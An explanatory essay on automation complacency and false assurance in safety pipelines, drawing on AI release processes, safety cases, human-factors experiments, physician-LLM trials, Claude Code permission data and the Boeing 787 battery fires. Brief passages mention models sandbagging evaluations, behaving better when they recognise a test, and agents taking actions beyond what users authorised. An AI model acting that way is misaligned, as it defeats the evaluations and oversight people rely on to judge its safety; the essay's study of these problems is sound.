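# Automation Complacency and False Assurance in Continuous Safety Pipelines

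## What a safety pipeline checks and what a pass can prove

A safety pipeline is a sequence of automated checks that an organisation runs on every new version of a system and often continues to run after release. Software companies use them to find out whether a change to a program has broken something, and AI developers run similar ones on each new version of a language model. Every check compares a measurement with a limit. A result within the limit is a pass, which teams usually show as green on a dashboard. A gate is a check whose failure stops a release or an operation.

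Safety pipelines work most of the time, and people who have seen a hundred green dashboards followed by uneventful releases look less closely at the next dashboard. Psychologists call this automation complacency. It can lead to unwarranted confidence, which safety engineers call false assurance. How much confidence a pass warrants depends on what the pipeline checks and how often an unsafe system would pass anyway.

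### One new version, from training to dashboard

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the pipeline the company used at the time to update GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. For each new version, engineers start with a pre-trained model and fine-tune it on good answers from people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers to prompts and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They test many small adjustments separately and combine them into a single candidate.

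OpenAI then runs offline evaluations, which test the candidate on datasets of questions without involving live users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Experienced staff also talk to the candidate to look for faults the automated tests might miss.

The company then runs safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch. In the spring of 2025, these mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. The company also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. Potentially frontier models also went through checks for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses.

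The team next runs an A/B test, trying the new version on a small number of users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If the results look good, the company releases the version to everyone and monitors early usage, and it can still go back to the previous version.

So a launch decision draws on different kinds of results. Some could have stopped the launch, some only inform it, and some are a colleague's impression after an afternoon of conversation. A dashboard hides these differences. Suppose a model refuses 99.1% of harmful requests, where the minimum is 99%, and passes another check by a wide margin but on only forty questions. The dashboard marks both results green, which hides the narrow margin of the first and the small sample of the second.

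Developers also repeat such checks over a model's life. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that companies' policies typically call for evaluation during training, before deployment and after deployment. One version of a model can pass many checks, and people may be tempted to treat the passes as cumulative evidence of safety.

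### How passes become evidence in a safety case

A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts (scope, objectives, arguments and evidence) and sketches what each might contain for a widely available AI model.

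In their sketch, the scope covers who can use the model and which safeguards surround it. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence consists of evaluation reports, red-teamers' findings and expert consultations. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a safety case of this kind would be sound.

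A pass is evidence for the lowest-level claims in a safety argument. If a model fails most of the tasks in a biology evaluation, for example, and its score stays within the limit, that result supports the claim that the model lacks one dangerous capability. That claim and similar ones about other capabilities support the conclusion that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. Each step needs its own justification. The pass establishes only that this version, with these prompts, scored below this limit on these tasks. To conclude that the model lacks the capability, the developer must also show that the testers drew out its full ability and that the tasks resemble the real danger.

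Developers cannot yet take the reliability of capability evaluations for granted. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), the UK's AI Security Institute lists among its open questions how far anyone can rely on these evaluations and whether future models might sandbag them by deliberately performing below their ability.

 Their conclusion is blunt: nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

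A row of green cells on its own is a checklist, which Buhl and colleagues explicitly distinguish from a safety case. A safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue about outcomes. Saying "We tested it with the best available techniques" is not enough, because that describes a process. Buhl and colleagues also report the standing criticism that safety cases can themselves create a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence either way.

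*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) links safety claims to live metrics, so that the argument is updated with new results as the system changes. New results do not show that the metrics are still relevant to the claims, so somebody has to decide when to reconsider that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends a developer's promise to update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also calls for attention to safety cases throughout a system's life.

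### Complacency, bias, false assurance and probative blindness

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants because it usually works. For example, an engineer might read fifty transcripts before each release, then stop after a long run of passes. She is complacent if the automated checks miss enough problems to make the reading worthwhile, but if they miss almost nothing, stopping is a reasonable way to save time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

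Automation bias means trusting an automated system's recommendation, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both forms, with people overlooking problems that a system fails to flag or acting on its incorrect advice. Unlike the complacent engineer, who never opened the log, a biased engineer reads in it that the model tried to delete files outside its own folder, but sees that no gate has failed and approves the release.

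Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, although overseers are probably subject to others.

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) defines false assurance as "unjustified confidence that safety goals have been met". It is a belief, and it can arise without any lapse of attention. A board member who has never seen the pipeline can hold it, and so can a diligent team that reads every result of a poor test.

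Rae and Alexander say a safety activity has "probative blindness" when it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to the knowledge it provides about real problems. They apply the term to a particular piece of work by particular people at a particular time, so a test method that was informative in March can be blind in June. They also distinguish "ensurance", which makes a system safer, from assessment, which determines how safe it is, and assurance, which demonstrates its safety to others. An evaluation run usually serves as both assessment and assurance, and it can keep reassuring people after it has stopped providing new information.

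Before the space shuttle flight STS-113 in 2002, a report put the probability that no insulating foam would break off one part of the fuel tank at 99%. The calculation left out several known cases of foam loss and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. On the next mission to launch, STS-107, foam from that area struck *Columbia*'s wing, and the orbiter broke up on re-entry. Investigators later estimated the probability of foam loss from that area at about 10%.

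In their case studies, Rae and Alexander also look for signs that the activity left decision-makers' beliefs unchanged. This criterion is too broad for a pipeline, because an honest pass that everyone expected also changes few beliefs. The relevant sign is the disproportion, which can be partly measured. Rae and Alexander write that regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would equally have revealed any danger. Bayes' rule shows how much the strength of the evidence for safety depends on that assumption.

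### What one pass is worth

Let *p* be the probability, before the check, that a version is unsafe. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of unsafe versions that fail the check, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of safe versions that fail it. An unsafe version passes with probability 1 − *c* and a safe one with probability 1 − *f*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a version is unsafe after a pass:

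P(unsafe | pass) = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If 100 of 1,000 versions are unsafe, so that *p* is 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, then 855 of the 900 safe versions pass. A check that catches 90% of unsafe versions lets 10 of them through, so about 1.2% of the 865 versions that pass are unsafe. If the check catches only 20%, it lets 80 through, and about 8.6% of the 935 versions that pass are unsafe.

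| Catch rate | Unsafe versions that pass | All versions that pass | Probability unsafe after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |

A pass looks the same whichever check in the table produced it. When the catch rate is 5%, equal to the false-alarm rate, safe and unsafe versions pass equally often, so the result gives no information about whether a version is safe. Weaker checks also block fewer versions. The check with a 20% catch rate passes 93.5% of versions, while the one with a 90% catch rate passes 86.5%, so a team that judged its checks by how rarely they delayed a release would keep the weaker one.

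False alarms hardly affect the value of a pass. Removing them all lowers the 1.2% to 1.1% and the 8.6% to 8.2%. Yet engineers notice false alarms because each one takes up somebody's morning, while a low catch rate causes no trouble until an unsafe version gets through. These numbers are illustrative, and a real team seldom knows its catch rate.

### How a pass loses its meaning

A check can move from near the top of that table to the bottom without any change on the dashboard. This can happen when the test suite goes stale, meaning that it no longer matches the system's current capabilities, uses or risks. Suppose a developer writes tests for a chatbot that can only produce text, then later gives the model a web browser and permission to run programs. The tests for harmful answers still pass, correctly, but none of them covers harmful actions. Buhl and colleagues include a partial remedy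 in their sketch. The safety case allows for a fixed amount of improvement in the model, and beyond that the developer must prepare a new one.

Optimisation against the suite means changing a system, a model or a measure to get a pass without a matching gain in safety. It need not be dishonest. A team that trains twenty candidates and releases the one with the best refusal score has selected partly for safety and partly for luck on those questions. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect, because a reward signal that resembles a gate trains the model to pass it. A team can also change the measure, for instance by raising the limit that the last version exceeded.

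A model can also pass because it recognises that it is being tested or what the test is for, which is called evaluation awareness. If it behaves better in tests than in use, a pass shows only how it behaves in tests.

A frozen assumption is a belief that a check or its environment depends on and that the pipeline never retests. For example, a team may believe that its test environment has no route to the internet, that the users in the trial resemble users in general, or that the grading program recognises a wrong answer. Unlike staleness, which develops over time, a frozen assumption may have been false from the first day. The two often occur together, because a team with a stale suite is usually assuming that the risks have not changed.

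### Why repetition does not remove a blind spot

Running a weak check more often helps when each run has a new chance of catching the fault. It does not help with a blind spot, which is a class of failures the check cannot detect.

With the same 10% prior, 1,000 versions include 900 that are safe and 100 that are unsafe. If the suite raises no false alarms, can detect only 50 of the unsafe versions, and catches half of the remaining detectable ones on each run, then a version that passes once has a 7.7% chance of being unsafe (75 out of 975). After five passes the chance is 5.4%. Unlimited passes would remove all the detectable cases but leave 50 unsafe versions among 950, or about 5.3%. In general, if the prior is *p* and the suite cannot detect a share *h* of unsafe cases, the probability cannot fall below *ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*), however many times the suite runs.

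After ten passes, the risk is still 5.3%, but someone who did not know about the blind spot would put it at 0.6%, less than an eighth of the true figure. They would see that the suite catches a quarter of all unsafe versions on its first run and assume that every later run has the same, independent chance of catching one.

Reliability engineers have met the same problem in testing safety-critical software. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that assuming independent tests can make reliability assessments "extremely optimistic". In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor can justify from a few stated beliefs and a run of tests without a failure. If the assessor is sure that the tests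 are independent, confidence approaches certainty as the run gets longer. Any doubt about independence changes how confidence responds to more passes, because an unbroken run could mean that the software is good, or that the tests are too easy or their grading misses failures.

For software that might be free of faults, worst-case confidence levels off below certainty as tests succeed. Salako and Zhao give the ceiling as θ / [θ + (1 − *b*)φ], where θ is the prior confidence that the software is faultless, φ is the prior confidence that test outcomes are positively correlated, and *b* is the failure probability that the assessor wants to rule out. With θ at 70%, *b* at one in 10,000 and, for illustration, φ at 10%, no number of successful tests can justify confidence above about 87.5%. If the software cannot be faultless, as they say is the case for the machine-learning software in self-driving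 cars, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls as the successes continue.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar reversal in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and cryptographic tests, where unanimous support can reduce confidence if a systemic failure is possible. The same could happen in a pipeline. Suppose the earlier check, with its 90% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate, runs independently each time, and there is a 1% chance that the test program is broken and passes everything. Four passes bring the probability that the version is unsafe down to about 0.14%, but after a hundred passes it is back up to 6.5%. A working check would almost certainly have raised a false alarm by then, so a hundred straight passes suggest that the program is broken and that its results are no evidence of safety.

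The size of the reversal depends on the assumptions. *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, questioned a press account of work by Gunn and colleagues in which unanimous witnesses at a police line-up are no more reliable than a random guess. It suggested that the result probably depended heavily on an independence assumption. The same caution applies to the hundred passes. If the test is deterministic, a safe version that passes once will always pass, so we learn little from the absence of false alarms.

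Salako and Zhao also find that, in their model of a self-driving car, a long enough test with a few failures can justify more confidence than an equally long test with none, because the failures are evidence that the tests can produce failures.

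## Experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

Psychologists varied how often an automated monitor failed and found that occasional failures can also keep people alert as they watch a system.

### Steady and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simplified flight simulator with three tasks. The volunteers used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels right. An automated system handled the third task, watching the engine gauges and correcting abnormal readings, and the volunteers had to step in whenever it missed one.

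For some participants, the automated system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the steady system noticed about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the variable system noticed about 82%. The difference appeared after roughly twenty minutes.

In a second experiment, volunteers had only to monitor the system. They detected malfunctions very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the system's reliability was steady or variable. So they could read the gauges well enough, and steady automation did not dull their attention by itself. Volunteers missed malfunctions when the automation was steady while other work also needed their attention.

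*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

The 1993 experiments compared two kinds of automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. She divided automation bias into omission errors (missing a problem that the aid does not announce) and commission errors (following the aid's wrong instruction).

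Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights containing 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

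| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but its own average is 59%.) The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

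Yet the aid improved performance overall. With it, the students gave about eleven more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are. In a safety pipeline, one missed fault can outweigh many small gains in accuracy.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who said it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered that question afterwards and may have been explaining their own mistakes. Still, people can rely on a system while they work even if they express doubts about it when asked.

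Skitka then tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Both members of a pair had to monitor the display, but the second also had to solve a sheet of multiplication problems. Pairs made as many errors as individuals. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions.

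The 2010 review states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result supports the narrower conclusion that training can reduce people's bias towards following wrong instructions from the automation, but much of that bias remains. Training is less effective against omissions, probably because nothing happens on the screen to remind people of what they learned.

### Rare faults and Bainbridge's argument

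Serious faults seldom get through most pipelines, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, a rough imitation of luggage screening. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

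Part of this may be motor habit. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared if searchers could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many had pressed "no" automatically and noticed the tool a moment too late. An engineer whose click releases the software immediately can't make that correction. Wolfe's group later found that in some harder searches people missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

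In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, explained why automation tends to leave people with monitoring work. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators still have to do the tasks the designers could not automate, watch the automatic system, and take over when it fails.

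Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited both to monitoring automation and to taking over from it. She cited vigilance research that found even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and the operator has to use them when something unusual has already gone wrong. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

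The usual way to keep operators attentive was to make them fill in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also sign a release form without taking in what it says. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

The 1993 experiments only partly support Bainbridge's argument. If monitoring were always too hard, the volunteers with no other task would also have missed malfunctions. But their system failed every few minutes, whereas Bainbridge was writing about displays on which almost nothing happens. The experiments therefore show that undistracted people can monitor automation that fails often, but not how well they would monitor automation that fails twice a year.

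### Whether complacency is a cause or a label

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed malfunctions do not prove complacency. A person watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even an ideal observer, who divides attention in the best possible way, will miss something on the others. To show that an operator was complacent, researchers must work out how often an ideal observer would check the automation and show that the operator checked it less often. Without this comparison, they wrote, claiming complacency "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

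Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, objected more broadly that complacency is one of a group of popular explanations that replace one label with another and that no evidence could refute. For example, an accident investigator who learns that a pilot missed a warning may conclude that the pilot was complacent, and then give complacency as the reason the pilot missed it, which explains nothing.

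Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Moray and Inagaki in 2008, and Parasuraman did so again in his 2010 review with Manzey. They argued that researchers can measure how people monitor a system separately from whether they miss a failure, for example by recording their eye movements or counting the readings they call up. In the review, Parasuraman and Manzey also accepted much of Moray and Inagaki's demand by treating behaviour as complacent only if people monitor a system less than some standard requires and the system's performance visibly suffers.

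Some experiments have tried to compare how much people check automation with how much they should. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had volunteers run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out in advance which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, and on average the volunteers checked fewer. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than the others, which is one argument for planting faults in a pipeline. But the standard was full verification, and an ideal observer with other work to do might also skip some readings.

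*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to what Moray and Inagaki wanted. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and calculates the best strategy, which was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored it in a way that incurred a higher penalty. The result depends on the penalties the modellers chose, and in some workplaces the best strategy will depend on reliability.

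When an engineer stops reading transcripts after a long run of passes, an observer can't tell from her behavior alone whether she is complacent. Suppose the reading takes her one hour per version, and a fault that reaches users creates 500 hours of work. Reading saves time overall only if it catches a fault in more than one version in 500. She is right to stop if the true rate is one in 1,000 but complacent if it is one in 50, and she behaves the same way in both cases.

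The objection therefore holds against judging a particular person complacent after an accident, but it weakens the experimental finding much less. In the 1993 study, the experimenters controlled how the automation behaved, and steady reliability caused busy people to miss more failures, whether or not they divided their attention badly. The effect can also be explained without a character flaw. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of a learning operator that reproduces both the drop in monitoring and the benefit of variable reliability.

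Even if an engineer was right to stop reading the transcripts, she can no longer use them to notice that faults have become more common. If the rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 50 after she stops, reading becomes worthwhile, but she doesn't have the evidence to know that. When a system keeps changing, it is therefore usually best to keep checking, even if only occasionally.

### Physicians with wrong advice from a language model

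Recent trials have tested professionals with AI systems that write fluent explanations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed twenty hours of training in using language models and evaluating their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

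Three other physicians scored the quality of the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group with some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. If the wrong advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the adjusted drop in reasoning scores for those cases was about 28 points.

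Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. The average therefore includes people who may never have seen the errors.

The trial had no group that worked without AI. One group of physicians had sound advice on all six cases and the other on only three, so some of the gap between them may come from the missing help and some from automation bias, in which physicians believed an error they would otherwise have avoided. An unaided group could have separated these effects, as it did in Skitka's study of students.

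*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small.

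General reminders to verify did not help Skitka's students, whereas these signals showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. But the signals were also automated, since the researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three other language models. If those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could appear beside a wrong diagnosis and give the physician another reason to accept it.

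### What an approval rate leaves out

Programmers now make similar decisions many times a day. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI developer Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex.

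An approval rate cannot show whether users review requests carefully. Suppose 3% of requests are for commands that a user should refuse. Someone who reads every request and refuses exactly those commands approves 97%, but so does someone who refuses 3% of requests at random, which stops only 3% of the bad commands on average. To tell them apart, we need to know how many of the requests were dangerous and which ones the users refused.

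The rate also leaves out requests that users have chosen not to see. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that users reject. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so this comparison does not measure attention to safety either.

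Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

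This is much better evidence than the approval rate, but the testers knew they were being evaluated and were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with real files at risk. The decline over a session may also reflect differences between testers. If the dangerous command appeared at a set time, people who clicked quickly would have seen more requests before it, and they may have been careless from the start.

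Anthropic published the study to support its decision to replace most human approvals with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews commands and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic conceded then that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

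The company also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The company did not assign users to modes at random, and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Together, the results are good evidence that auto mode is safer than inattentive approval. They provide little evidence of how well users who see far fewer approval requests will notice the dangerous commands that auto mode lets through.

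### From one operator to an organisation

Most of these experiments put one person in front of a display for an hour or two. A company's release decision may involve dozens of people over several weeks, and most of them see only a summary. Engineers choose the checks, a manager reads the dashboard, and an executive hears that everything passed. Each may assume that somebody else has looked at the details. Skitka's experiment with pairs suggests that adding a second person does not solve the problem, but two students at one screen are a poor model of a company, where reviewers can have different expertise and the authority to stop a release.

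An organisation can also fail to act on a problem that someone has noticed. Participants in the experiments could respond to a problem by pressing a button, but someone in a company has to persuade others, who may overrule her because the automated results look good. This happened to testers at OpenAI in 2025.

Pipelines also differ from these experiments in the quality of the other evidence available. Skitka's students could have found every error by looking at gauges they knew to be accurate. A team releasing an AI model often has no such gauge, because the tests are its main source of information. Watching the dashboard more closely will not reveal a problem that the tests do not cover. The experiments therefore support the prediction that when pipeline checks nearly always pass and the staff have other work, people will miss some of the warnings available to them. Laboratory detection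 rates do not establish how often this happens in real release decisions.

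## The Boeing 787 battery and the Nimrod aircraft: assessments that missed the danger

Accident investigators can reconstruct approval decisions in detail, though usually only those that went wrong. The people who approved the Boeing 787's batteries and the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft worked mostly with documents, meetings and one-off tests. Their mistakes show how much false assurance can arise without an automated pipeline, and which mistakes a pipeline might have corrected or made worse.

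### One nail through one cell

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston's airport, and a mechanic found one of its two main lithium-ion batteries on fire. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Nobody died, but aviation authorities grounded the 787. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells started the Boston fire. That cell went into thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure, and its heat caused the other seven to do the same.

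Boeing had considered short circuits of this kind but believed the damage would stay within one cell, largely because of a test in November 2006 by GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery. Its engineers drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery. The cell heated up and vented, releasing smoke, while its neighbours grew warmer but did not vent. GS Yuasa, Boeing and Thales, the contractor between them, concluded that a short circuit would not spread from cell to cell or cause a fire. They later told the NTSB that they had done other nail tests but had no records of them.

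The engineers had tested a preproduction battery at roughly the temperature of the aircraft's equipment bay in flight, without the electrical grounding that connects the battery case to the aircraft. After the 2013 incidents, the NTSB worked with the testing company UL to repeat the test under other conditions, and the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) ran three more tests.

| Test | Temperature | Grounded | Did thermal runaway spread? |
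|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 50–59°F | No | No |
| NTSB and UL | 52–57°F | Yes | No |
| NTSB and UL | 158°F | No | Yes, to every cell |
| JTSB | 86°F | No | No |
| JTSB | 86°F | Yes | Yes, to several cells |
| JTSB | 158°F | Yes | Yes, to several cells |

The 2006 result was probably genuine, since the damage also stayed within one cell in the other ungrounded battery tested below the maximum operating temperature of 158°F (70°C). But it was little evidence of how a hot or grounded battery would behave. Even the later tests are too few to show exactly when runaway spreads, and the NTSB criticised GS Yuasa for not repeating its test on several batteries.

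The companies redesigned the battery twice after the nail test. An automated pipeline would have repeated the test on each new design, so Boeing would not have relied on a result from an outdated one. But if each test had used the same cool temperature and ungrounded battery, the battery might well have passed every time, giving Boeing three passes to cite instead of one.

At a 2013 hearing, Boeing's representative cited two other results. A cell had vented during a laboratory test in 2009 without setting off its neighbours, and thermal runaway had not spread in the battery's qualification tests. The NTSB rejected both as evidence because the 2009 venting was an accident during a test of the whole electrical system, and none of the qualification tests had put a cell into runaway.

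Contrary evidence came in the same month as the nail test, when a development battery went into thermal runaway while a supplier was charging it and the fire spread to the supplier's building. Investigators never established the cause but suspected an internal short circuit, followed by the overcharging of at least one other cell. The companies added protection against charging faults, and Boeing's safety assessment treated overcharging as the only known way the battery could catch fire.

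### A failure rate from batteries on the ground

Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. (Rae and Alexander give one in ten billion, but the NTSB examined the certification documents directly.) Both incidents happened before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right and the events independent, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about one in 74,000. The observed rate was one in 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate, although two events allow only a rough estimate.

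The prediction was based on about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had already sold, none of which had vented. Such a record can support a low failure rate, because a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate after no failures at about three divided by the total hours of operation. To support Boeing's figure for an eight-cell battery, the 14,000 cells would each need to have run for about 17,000 hours, or two years, which is quite possible.

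The weak step was applying the industrial cells' record to an aircraft battery. The NTSB accepted that GS Yuasa's method was normal for components that face similar stresses, but it found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of battery were used. Changes in altitude, for example, put stresses on the 787's cells that the industrial cells never experienced. By the time Boeing finished its assessment in September 2009, two development batteries for the 787 had failed, yet the predicted rate still came from the industrial cells. More hours of trouble-free industrial service would have lowered the estimate further without making it more relevant to the 787.

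### Scans that could not show the defects

GS Yuasa inspected finished cells with computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to image the inside of an object. Inspectors looked for bad welds and stray debris and rejected fewer than 1% of cells. NTSB investigators who visited the factory found that the images were too coarse to show individual layers of the cell's windings, the long sheets of metal foil and separator that workers roll up and flatten to fit the case. GS Yuasa said it had not known that small pieces of debris might not be visible either.

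Flattening the windings could also wrinkle them, and GS Yuasa had no inspection for wrinkles formed at that stage. The NTSB scanned 40 cells from five batteries and found wrinkled or separated windings in all of them. In one disassembled cell, laboratory technicians found 61 clusters of silvery deposits, and samples contained lithium. Lithium deposits can grow until they cause a short circuit.

Rae and Alexander describe the inspections as intended to detect both debris and wrinkles. But the NTSB's account suggests that the scans were too coarse to show some of the debris inspectors wanted to find, and that nobody had asked the inspectors to look for wrinkles. The fire destroyed the evidence of what caused the short circuit in Boston, so neither defect is a proven cause.

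A low rejection rate can mean that a factory makes good cells or that its inspectors miss the bad ones. The NTSB thought most of the evidence pointed to poor inspection. It added that inspectors worked long shifts and that people get worse at spotting rare defects over time, which agrees with the laboratory research. But even an alert inspector could not have seen a wrinkle that did not appear in the image.

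Automating the inspection would have eliminated inspector fatigue, but the images would still have been coarse. If engineers had also trained the software on cells that inspectors had approved, it would have learned to accept wrinkled cells. It could then have approved wrinkled cells more consistently and in greater numbers than the inspectors did.

### How each reviewer relied on the last

GS Yuasa analysed how the battery could fail. Boeing based its own analysis on that work and combined it with other analyses in a safety assessment of the aircraft's electrical system. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf reviewed the assessment. None of them caught the assumption that a short circuit would stay within one cell, which Boeing had neither stated explicitly nor justified. Rae and Alexander describe the result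 as an "inverted pyramid", in which each analysis endorsed the one below it and all of them relied on a few inadequate tests. Extra reviewers who shared the assumption added little, just as rerunning a test does not reveal faults it cannot detect.

The hidden assumption also affected which tests Boeing ran. One of the FAA's special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries required a design that prevented uncontrolled rises in temperature. But Boeing did not expect runaway to spread, so it wrote no requirement for how the battery should perform with one cell already in runaway. Without that requirement, reviewers were less likely to notice that a test was missing, and the FAA never asked for one.

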